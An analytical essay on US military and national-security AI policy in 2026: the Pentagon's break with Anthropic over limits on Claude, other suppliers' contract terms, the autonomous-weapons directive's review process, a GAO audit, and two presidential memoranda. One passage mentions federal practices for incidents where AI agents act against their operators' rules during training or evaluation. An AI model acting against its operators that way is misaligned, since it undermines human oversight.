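The Pentagon objects to an unelected supplier having any say in how the military uses Claude. This objection doesn't depend on any plan to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it has no such plan. If a company adds its own limits, officers who are unsure whether a use is allowed must either guess how the company would interpret those limits or ask it, possibly in the middle of an operation. The 4 December offer to take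 calls about exceptions gave a concrete example of this problem. A supplier that dislikes the work can decline it, as Anthropic offered to do.

This is a good argument for changing suppliers but a much weaker one for the label, because the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic in the ordinary way and told its contractors to use other models for its work. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover Anthropic's role as a subcontractor in other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael never raised this problem in his memo and that existing rules appeared to have ways of handling it.

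Anthropic gives a different argument for each of its two limits. Its argument for the limit on autonomous weapons is mainly about engineering. The company says that Claude makes mistakes it can't yet prevent, and it is fairly ordinary for a manufacturer to warn a customer against using a product beyond its tested limits. This limit could lapse as models improve. Its argument for the limit on surveillance is that requiring uses to be lawful protects people less than it used to. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. When an analyst needed days to build a profile of one person from such data, the work involved protected nearly everyone. A model could build profiles of millions of people, and each step might still be legal.

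Besides its technical objections, Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei publicly conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. These positions are consistent if the company is only deciding what to sell, but they are harder to reconcile when the military already depends on the product, because a refusal to sell then affects ongoing operations.

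Others think neither side should settle the matter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief in support of Anthropic, argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and it would outlast any one contract or secretary. It would also answer the objection that nobody elected the suppliers. Katsas came close to the same point. The majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance the risks, but under a statute that Congress wrote and can amend.

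The weakness of this proposal is that Congress often takes years to pass a law on a contested subject, while the Pentagon is adopting new models within months. In the meantime, the Pentagon decides what limits apply. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit government use, which makes it less likely that a supplier will try to set limits again.

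### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The published extracts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

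Google followed in April with the terms described earlier. Less is public about the other companies' contracts for classified networks, but Hegseth's January order requires all of them to include "any lawful use" wording.

| | Limits in the contract | What they rest on | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | The company's own terms, even where the law allows more | The Pentagon |
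| OpenAI, as revised in March 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and no independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Mostly existing law and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon, and possibly OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026 | The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | A statement of intent, with no right to veto lawful decisions | Probably only the Pentagon |

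On paper, OpenAI's limits are close to the ones Anthropic refused to drop, but they differ mainly in the conditions attached. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare applied whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to rules the Pentagon already has to follow, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit such weapons. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. If a court agreed, the Pentagon could not loosen the contract by rewriting its own policy. The surveillance wording also leaves room for argument, because an agency that collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners could say that it did not do so intentionally.

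OpenAI may have the advantage in detecting breaches. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would take part. Anthropic had the firmest wording of the three but couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. It is not public how much OpenAI's staff can see in practice, and they could not lawfully tell outsiders about a breach they found on a classified network. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees, but he was not a neutral judge, since he led a rival company that had just lost its Pentagon business.

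A supplier that discovered a breach could complain, sue, or stop providing the service, and only stopping service would give it immediate leverage. But on the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company that can cut off the Pentagon's access might be a supply chain risk, whatever its reasons for doing so.

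## The Pentagon's own rules for AI and the 2026 audit of them

The suppliers' contracts now add little to existing rules, so most of the practical limits on American military AI are ones the Pentagon wrote for itself. They are a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, a set of ethical principles from 2020, a 2021 memo on "Responsible AI", and a 2022 plan for carrying out the memo. In October 2026 the GAO reported how far the Pentagon had put the Responsible AI rules into practice.

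### Five principles and a public consultation

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Over 15 months the board interviewed more than 100 experts, held public listening sessions and invited written comments. It published its proposals in October 2019, and the defense secretary adopted a slightly weaker version on 21 February 2020. For example, the board wanted the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias, while the final text promises to "minimize" it. The Pentagon appears to have written its later AI rules without a comparable public consultation.

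The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists the five principles:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgement and care, and stay responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
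- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** staff can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principle of reliability is easier to apply to target-recognition software than to chatbots. A tool that finds tanks in images has a well-defined use, and testers can measure how often it fails. GenAI.mil gives staff a general-purpose model to use on almost any unclassified task, and nobody can test it on all of those tasks in advance.

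### The tenets and the 64 efforts

In May 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memo with six tenets covering governance, soldiers' trust in the AI they use, the product life cycle from design to retirement, checks on requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. The tenets are more practical than the principles. One calls for "real-time monitoring" of AI in service, KJZZ reports. Hicks also told the Pentagon's AI office to set up a working council of colonels and civilians of equal rank to write a plan, according to MeriTalk.

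The U.S. Department of Defense released its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022. It divides the work into 64 efforts, each with a lead office. The Pentagon also replaced a three-star steering group with a four-star governing council. Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, asked in FedScoop which matters the new council would decide and which it would only advise on. The deputy head of the AI office did not give a firm answer.

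These rules don't bind programme managers very tightly. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, told NPR in a story published by KJZZ that the tenets are "a memo" rather than a departmental instruction, though people who build AI at the Pentagon understand them to be important. However, Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in weapons to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the 2022 plan.

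### The directive's standard of human judgement

The directive covers autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With both kinds, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

This rule covers how engineers design a weapon and how commanders can use it. A commander could satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch, without approving each attack. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Breaking Defense found that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits.

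Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate" level is or who decides. It also noticed that the new text replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal duty, with "will". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional.

One argument for leaving the standard loose is that a single fixed rule would be too strict for some weapons or too lax for others. The crew of a missile-defence battery may have seconds to react, while the operator of a slow drone over open sea may have an hour. But because the standard is loose, an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon fails it.

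Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). People usually take that phrase to mean that a person approves each attack, but the directive sets out a procedure for authorizing weapons that can attack without such approval.

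The directive also excludes autonomous cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. Maven proposes targets but does not fire on them, so the directive probably doesn't cover it, even though its suggestions may influence who is killed more than many weapons do.

### One weapon's path through the review

Take an invented drone that circles over an area ten kilometres square, searches for one model of enemy air-defence radar, and dives into any that it finds. Under the directive, it would go through these steps:

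1. **Classification.** The operator chooses the area and the model of radar, but not the individual radar. The directive treats a model of vehicle as too broad to be a "specific target group", so the drone is autonomous. If the operator had to pick out each radar, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would skip the senior review, unless it also had a mode for attacking alone.
2. **Exemptions.** An autonomous weapon skips the senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The same goes for supervised weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles. Both exemptions cover attacks on objects only, not on people. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming. The radar hunter goes looking for its targets and destroys them, so it qualifies for none of these.
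3. **First review.** Before formal development, three officials must approve the drone: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that its design allows for human judgement, keeps it within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
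4. **Testing.** Testers try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, perhaps with decoys. They must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.
5. **Second review.** Before the drone enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The officials now check test results, operator training and a finished legal review.
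6. **Later changes.** If the army wants the drone to hunt supply trucks as well, its target set has probably changed enough to require both reviews again. An update that recognises the same radars more accurately might not.

Any reviewing official may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in "cases of urgent military need". The waiver removes the senior review but not the duties to test the weapon and check that it is legal. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't define urgency.

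The review is fairly demanding for an internal rule. Named senior officials must sign off on a weapon twice, and it covers modifications as well as new designs. But everyone who takes part works for the Pentagon, including the members of the working group, who must be federal employees or serving soldiers. The results aren't public either. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked which weapons had gone or would go through the review, and officials declined to say. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

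### What the GAO found

The Senate's report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill prompted the audit, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO published the audit on 14 October 2026. In part of it, GAO checked whether the Pentagon had done what it planned, and the rest is a survey.

Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after its adoption. The Responsible AI Division, which runs this work inside the Pentagon's AI office, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials explained that the division had been busy with guidance on generative AI and other tasks. Four parts of the Pentagon told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that during the gap they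 had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

These are simple counts, and every effort counts equally toward the 29, although a missing training course matters less than a missing test standard. The counts also matter for the weapons directive, under which three senior reviewers are supposed to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the 2022 plan, because almost half of that plan was unfinished.

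Officials told GAO that they probably wouldn't fill the vacancies while the AI office reorganised after moving under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who wrote the risk memo on Anthropic, now oversees both the office responsible for adopting AI quickly and the division responsible for caution. He is also one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

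The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the staffing gap. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to judge its response. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations, about who does what in AI projects and who belongs to the AI workforce. GAO had found in 2023 that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI staff.

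### What ten projects can show

GAO surveyed officials from 10 parts of the Pentagon about 10 projects, including tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping commanders make decisions. Most said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

| Answer | Projects | Range for all projects, if the ten were a random sample | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
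| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | The rules ask teams to look for risks |
| Requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% | Staff may have written them without the tenets in mind and still asked for sound testing |
| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | The project may be years from service, or a colleague may know |

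The ranges are standard 95 percent confidence intervals, and they are so wide that readers can infer little from "four in ten" about the Pentagon's other 300 or more projects. Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because ExecutiveGov describes the projects as "selected" and nothing suggests that GAO drew them at random. The answers also came from people involved in the projects, who had some reason to make them look good.

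The survey was small, but it found that five years after the Hicks memo, at least four projects had requirements that their own officials considered out of line with the tenets. Engineers build to the requirements and testers measure against them, so a project that starts with the wrong ones is expensive to correct later.

The figure of six is the easiest to misread. Finding risks in its software is part of a team's job, and I would worry at least as much about the four officials who reported none. Their projects may have been harmless or at an early stage, or nobody may have looked for risks.

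Uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying because AI systems can lose accuracy after they are fielded. Maven's users noticed drops in its accuracy because they were watching for them. If nobody monitors a fielded system, the last test before deployment may provide the last reliable measure of its accuracy.

### The "AI-first" strategy

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy sets a different priority, calling for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" and for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles, the tenets and the directive are all policy, so as written, the strategy could let the board waive their requirements. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable".

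By then the Pentagon had cut the staff who check weapons independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46, on the grounds that much of its work was redundant. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major weapons and directs data collection after fielding. The Pentagon also moved in early 2025 to close the offices it had created to reduce civilian deaths. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm (Gallego (2026)).

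Military doctrine is also moving toward a larger role for AI, with some qualifications. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting manual without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes a future shift from today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". But these passages come from a chapter about the future, and the revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

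### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed services' separate drone efforts. The Pentagon had already put its unmanned systems under one portfolio manager in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the headquarters should begin limited operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

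The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which probably means it could develop and buy weapons, as the Army and Navy do, as well as help forces use them. Special Operations Command already does both, and the directive gives its commander the same duties as the heads of the services. The Pentagon would presumably have to amend the directive to give the new commander those duties too. Until then, the directive would still apply, because it covers every organisation in the department, but it would be less clear who had to submit a weapon for review.

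Creating a command of this kind requires an act of Congress. Without one, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the command in the annual defence bill was doubtful. Hegseth may therefore have to start with a smaller organisation under existing powers.

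### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

A presidential order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. There appear to be no public reports of a new version as of early December. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 text is still in force and the update is three months late.

That silence is only moderate evidence that no new directive exists. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release and briefed reporters on it, so a new one would normally become known quickly. But the revised targeting manual went unnoticed for about two months, and nothing in the public record rules out an internal version or interim guidance.

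Nobody outside the Pentagon can therefore say what the update changes. The order's stated aim is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the senior review seems the part most likely to shrink. Officials could widen the exemptions, merge the two reviews into one, or let less senior people approve weapons. Even a small change of wording could have a large effect. If a particular model of radar counted as a specific target group, the hypothetical drone would become semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

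Some people who know the directive are not alarmed. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current text can accommodate new technology, and that the military will want reliable weapons whatever the directive requires. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said any AI policy may be out of date within six months. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. That disagreement is a good reason for a revision, but not for weaker reviews.

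Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He wanted answers by 26 June, before officials had finished the text. A week after sending the letter, he had received no reply. Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing those parts on its own.

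### Speed as a form of safety

The Pentagon argues for moving quickly because delay can kill soldiers too. The clearest example is a memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth reissued with corrections in November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A base without an approved defence stays exposed until one is approved. According to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*), the memo tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, generally finish legal reviews within 10 days, and reuse earlier test data where it fits. They may also grant temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

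Much of this is sensible. Repeating a safety review of the same system in the same configuration adds no protection. The memo also gives every barrier a named owner and a deadline, which is more than GAO found in the working council. But it gives officials an incentive to approve requests, because those who refuse must send written reasons to a central task force, and the release mentions no such duty for approvals. Many automated counter-drone weapons also probably qualify for the directive's exemption for local defence, which leaves the faster legal and safety reviews among the main checks on them.

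Critics reply that an unreliable weapon endangers the side that uses it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows soldiers what a system can do and when to distrust it. Gallego adds that an allied country may close its bases or airspace to US forces if an American weapon kills civilians there, which gives adversaries a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into killing them. GAO treats responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster, since problems found late cause more delay than problems found early.

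Both arguments are about safety, and which is stronger depends on the weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base attacks objects in a small area, responds to an existing threat, and has often been tested elsewhere. Delay does visible harm, and mistakes are usually limited, though a stray interceptor can still hit something. The radar-hunting drone would search a hundred square kilometres without supervision, and there might be civilians in that area. Its mistakes would be harder to notice, and few soldiers would die during the months a review takes.

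Fast decisions also depend on up-to-date data. Early in the war with Iran, US forces struck a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The target data, which was reportedly out of date, listed the building as a military site. It is not publicly established that AI played a part, but software using the same records would repeat such a mistake at a much higher rate.

The Pentagon could also test faster without removing checks by adopting methods from companies that bring complex products to market quickly. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of such companies, as MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes. The companies involve testers from the start, test in short cycles and use digital models of the product. The Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely did not call for these methods. The Pentagon fully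 accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The methods need skilled testers, however, and the Pentagon has halved the office that supervises them.

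## Two presidential memoranda on national security AI

The Pentagon's rules don't apply to the CIA or the FBI. Only Congress or the president can set rules that cover every American security agency, and two presidents have each done so since 2024. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, twelve days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump revoked it on 5 June 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11).

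Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an archived copy of Biden's text, includes orders to speed up purchasing, hire specialists and make it easier for new companies to compete for contracts. The memoranda differ mainly in their safeguards. Biden's were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied whenever an agency used AI as part of a national security system.

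### What the 2024 framework prohibited

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Two of the prohibitions, on suppressing speech and on discrimination, covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Under the other seven, agencies could not use AI to:

- profile or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights, such as free speech
- detect people's emotions, without a lawful and justified reason
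- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's asylum claim or entry to the country
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had tested the software rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

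Some of these rules were narrower than they look. For example, an agency that tracked a protester because of both a speech and a plane ticket was not acting "solely" on the speech. The rule on casualty estimates probably mattered most in practice, because it covered decision-support software such as Maven, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover.

### High-impact uses, AI officers and waivers

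Agencies could go ahead with "high-impact" uses if they followed minimum safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that several activities were high-impact, including real-time tracking by biometrics alone, labelling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and running malicious software that spreads or rewrites itself without human oversight. The Pentagon's directive continued to govern AI in weapons.

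Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to:

1. Record its purpose, benefits and risks, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.
2. Assess the quality of the data, or get a description from the supplier if the agency could not see the data itself.
3. Test the system in a realistic setting.
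4. Have someone outside the development team evaluate it, "to the extent practicable".
5. Look for factors that could cause unlawful discrimination, such as large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
6. Train the operators and guard against their trusting the software too much.

Once the system was in service, the agency had to keep monitoring it, review it periodically, and protect staff who reported misuse.

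Each agency also needed a chief AI officer, who chaired a board of senior officials from its legal, privacy, budget and other offices. Every year the agency had to give the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact AI uses, but the framework did not require it to publish the list.

The AI officer could waive any minimum safeguard for up to a year and could renew the waiver. A waiver required a written finding that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to consult civil liberties staff and tell the national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the total number of waivers each year. The nine prohibited uses could not be waived.

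These rules were detailed, but the executive branch enforced all of them on itself. The AI officer was supposed to both manage the risks and remove barriers to adoption, and also decided when to waive the safeguards. Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following the safeguards. By then, the officials who had to enforce the framework had been working for three months under a different president from the one who issued it.

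### Trump's four pillars

NSPM-11 has no list of high-impact uses and no set of minimum safeguards. The White House text sets out four "pillars" of policy:

- **Adoption:** agencies find tasks where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give staff the newest frontier models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
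- **Assurance:** they make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that suppliers can't take it away.
- **Accountability:** they don't use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The assurance pillar contains the rule that most affects suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that the mission depends on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether government approval would also allow a supplier to have the ability to disable a system, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet released with the memorandum, implies that it would.

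The word "capability" makes the rule very broad. A company that runs its model in its own cloud can always cut off the service, whatever it has promised, while one that installs a fixed copy on the government's computers can't. Read strictly, the rule therefore fits Anthropic's arrangement, in which the supplier has no access to the deployed model, better than OpenAI's, which is cloud-only with safety filters that the company controls. But agencies may satisfy the rule "through contractual clauses or other means", so a promise not to cut off the service may be enough.

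NSPM-11 also orders the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants the contract. The order also applies to companies that work only as subcontractors.

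Given the dispute with Anthropic, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues are probably right that the order is aimed at suppliers' usage limits, but the text never mentions them. Most duties under the four pillars fall on agencies, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to breach them. A supplier that stated its limits before signing and never touched a deployed system could argue that it had complied. NSPM-11 does not define a "pattern" or give the company a hearing before the contract ends.

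Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year, which let an agency keep a supplier that it would otherwise have to drop. Reasons include urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. Agency heads must personally report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Biden's waivers also lasted for up to a year, but they excused an agency from a safeguard.

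### The documents due by October

Much of NSPM-11 consists of instructions to write other documents. Besides the overdue update of Directive 3000.09, three were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026: a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for secure computing centres and a range for testing AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the memorandum also gives the weapons directive its first fixed revision cycle, with a review every year. Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough to work out how changes to the directive would affect the risks to American troops.

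A further set was due within 120 days, by 3 October. It included faster purchasing procedures, standard methods for testing national security AI, and a joint strategy for managing its risks.

The governance policy matters most for safeguards because it comes closest to replacing Biden's framework. NSPM-11 assigns it to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, a cybersecurity body whose structure Trump set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The policy must include reporting requirements and should be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian rules in Vought's memorandum, which also require minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. If the committee follows that instruction closely, much of what Trump revoked could return in another form.

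Like the new weapons directive, this policy does not appear to be public as of early December. Agencies could have met most of the other deadlines without outsiders noticing, because the annex is secret, the computing plan need not be published, and the testing methods go to White House officials first and will be published only "where appropriate".

In October, the NSA and two civilian agencies released ten voluntary practices for companies that develop frontier models. They cover how to handle incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that officials presented the practices as progress on the 2025 AI Action Plan. They might also look like a follow-up to NSPM-11, which defines "AI incident response", but no provision in its public text uses the term. The drafters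 may have cut such a provision or saved it for the annex.

### One surveillance tool under both sets of rules

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to buy a commercial model that scores people for likely links to terrorism, using travel records, phone data and online posts. Analysts would put the people with the highest scores under surveillance. The agency screens a million people, of whom 100 are real threats. The model catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one percent of everyone else, so the supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate. Yet the agency ends up with about 10,090 names, and fewer than one in a hundred is a real threat.

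Biden's framework probably would not have prohibited this tool, because the tool uses more than people's opinions, but it would almost certainly have counted as high-impact. The framework presumed that any AI that "significantly influences" who gets classified as a suspected terrorist was high-impact, and a ranking that determines whose file an analyst opens has that influence. This is true even if analysts use the score only to decide where to look, as the agency could have argued and as the Israeli army roughly argues in defense of the Gospel.

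| | Biden's framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tool | Officials chosen by the agency, and senior leaders if the risks are significant | Left to the agency; its head is accountable |
| What the agency tests | Performance in realistic conditions, data quality, and differences in accuracy between groups | Security, reliability and function, by methods due in October |
| Who receives reports | The agency's AI board gets the evaluation, and the national security adviser gets the annual inventory | Left to the governance policy; two White House advisers hear of exceptions for suppliers |
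| What the public can learn | The number of waivers, general guidance, and the unclassified part of an annual oversight report | Perhaps the general testing methods and risk strategy |

Realistic testing under the framework should have revealed the 10,000 false alarms before anyone came under surveillance. The agency would then have had to decide whether finding 90 real threats justified them. It might have decided yes, or its AI officer might have waived the testing for a year. But someone would have had to put the reasons in writing, and officials outside the project would probably have seen them.

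Under NSPM-11, the main question is whether the surveillance is lawful and authorized. If the agency's lawyers conclude that it is, nothing in the public text requires the agency to weigh the benefits against the harm to people wrongly flagged. The testing methods might fill part of this gap, but a model can be reliable in the memorandum's sense, performing as required without failure, and still produce a list that is 99 percent innocent people. A supplier with a term against mass surveillance could also lose its contract.

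Under either president, the public and the people the tool flagged would probably not have learned that it existed. The framework's provisions on telling individuals that AI had contributed to a decision covered federal employees and job applicants, but not targets of surveillance.

Congress could still ask the supplier about the tool, but this has become harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, according to the law firm of Barbee-Garrett and colleagues. The contractors must also withhold any communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege.

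### The case for the new memorandum

Supporters mostly praise the faster purchasing. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Giovanni Rocco welcomed the plans to bring in advanced models from several vendors and recruit more technical staff. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* supports the memorandum on the grounds of rivalry with other countries.

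Having several suppliers helps an agency cope if one of them goes bankrupt, raises its prices or falls out with the government. The agency can also compare models and drop one that performs badly.

The White House goes further in its fact sheet, blaming NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" and for burdening agencies with "ideological mandates". Little in NSM-25's text supports the complaint about vendors. The memorandum directed officials to recommend purchasing rules that would keep the market competitive and give the government access to a wide range of AI systems. The Pentagon also awarded its four frontier-model contracts while NSM-25 was in force.

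The complaint about ideology has slightly more merit, because the framework directed AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in how their agencies governed AI. But most of the safeguards had nothing to do with equity or inclusion. Even the check on accuracy across demographic groups is partly an ordinary engineering test, since a face-recognition tool that fails on one group will miss suspects as well as misidentify innocent people.

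### A mixed verdict and two objections

Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, gave separate and more mixed assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of using contracts, testing and competition between suppliers to gain some control, because the government depends on AI it did not build and can't replicate. But Nguyen argues that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what counts as a lawful use.

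Nguyen also contrasts Trump's in-house testing with Biden's reliance on voluntary tests by a civilian standards body, which makes the difference look larger than it is. NSM-25 assigned the civilian body to test frontier models for dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons. Agencies were already responsible for evaluating the systems they planned to use for national security.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, finds "more continuity than change". Both presidents relied on a human chain of command and held commanders responsible for how they used AI. His main worry is whether anyone will trust this White House to apply the accountability language, given its view of its own powers. He is right that the principles are similar, but the procedures differ. The prohibited uses, the inventories and the public count of waivers are gone, at least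 until the governance policy appears. Outsiders who distrust the people applying a principle have more reason to want procedures that leave a record.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made this a central objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It criticised NSPM-11 for telling agencies to respect constitutional rights without explaining how. EPIC also noted that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also apply to many noncitizens. A memorandum can't cancel those protections, and this one requires agencies to follow applicable law, but the wording could still influence what officials check for. In the invented case, an agency might count the citizens the model wrongly flagged but not the permanent residents.

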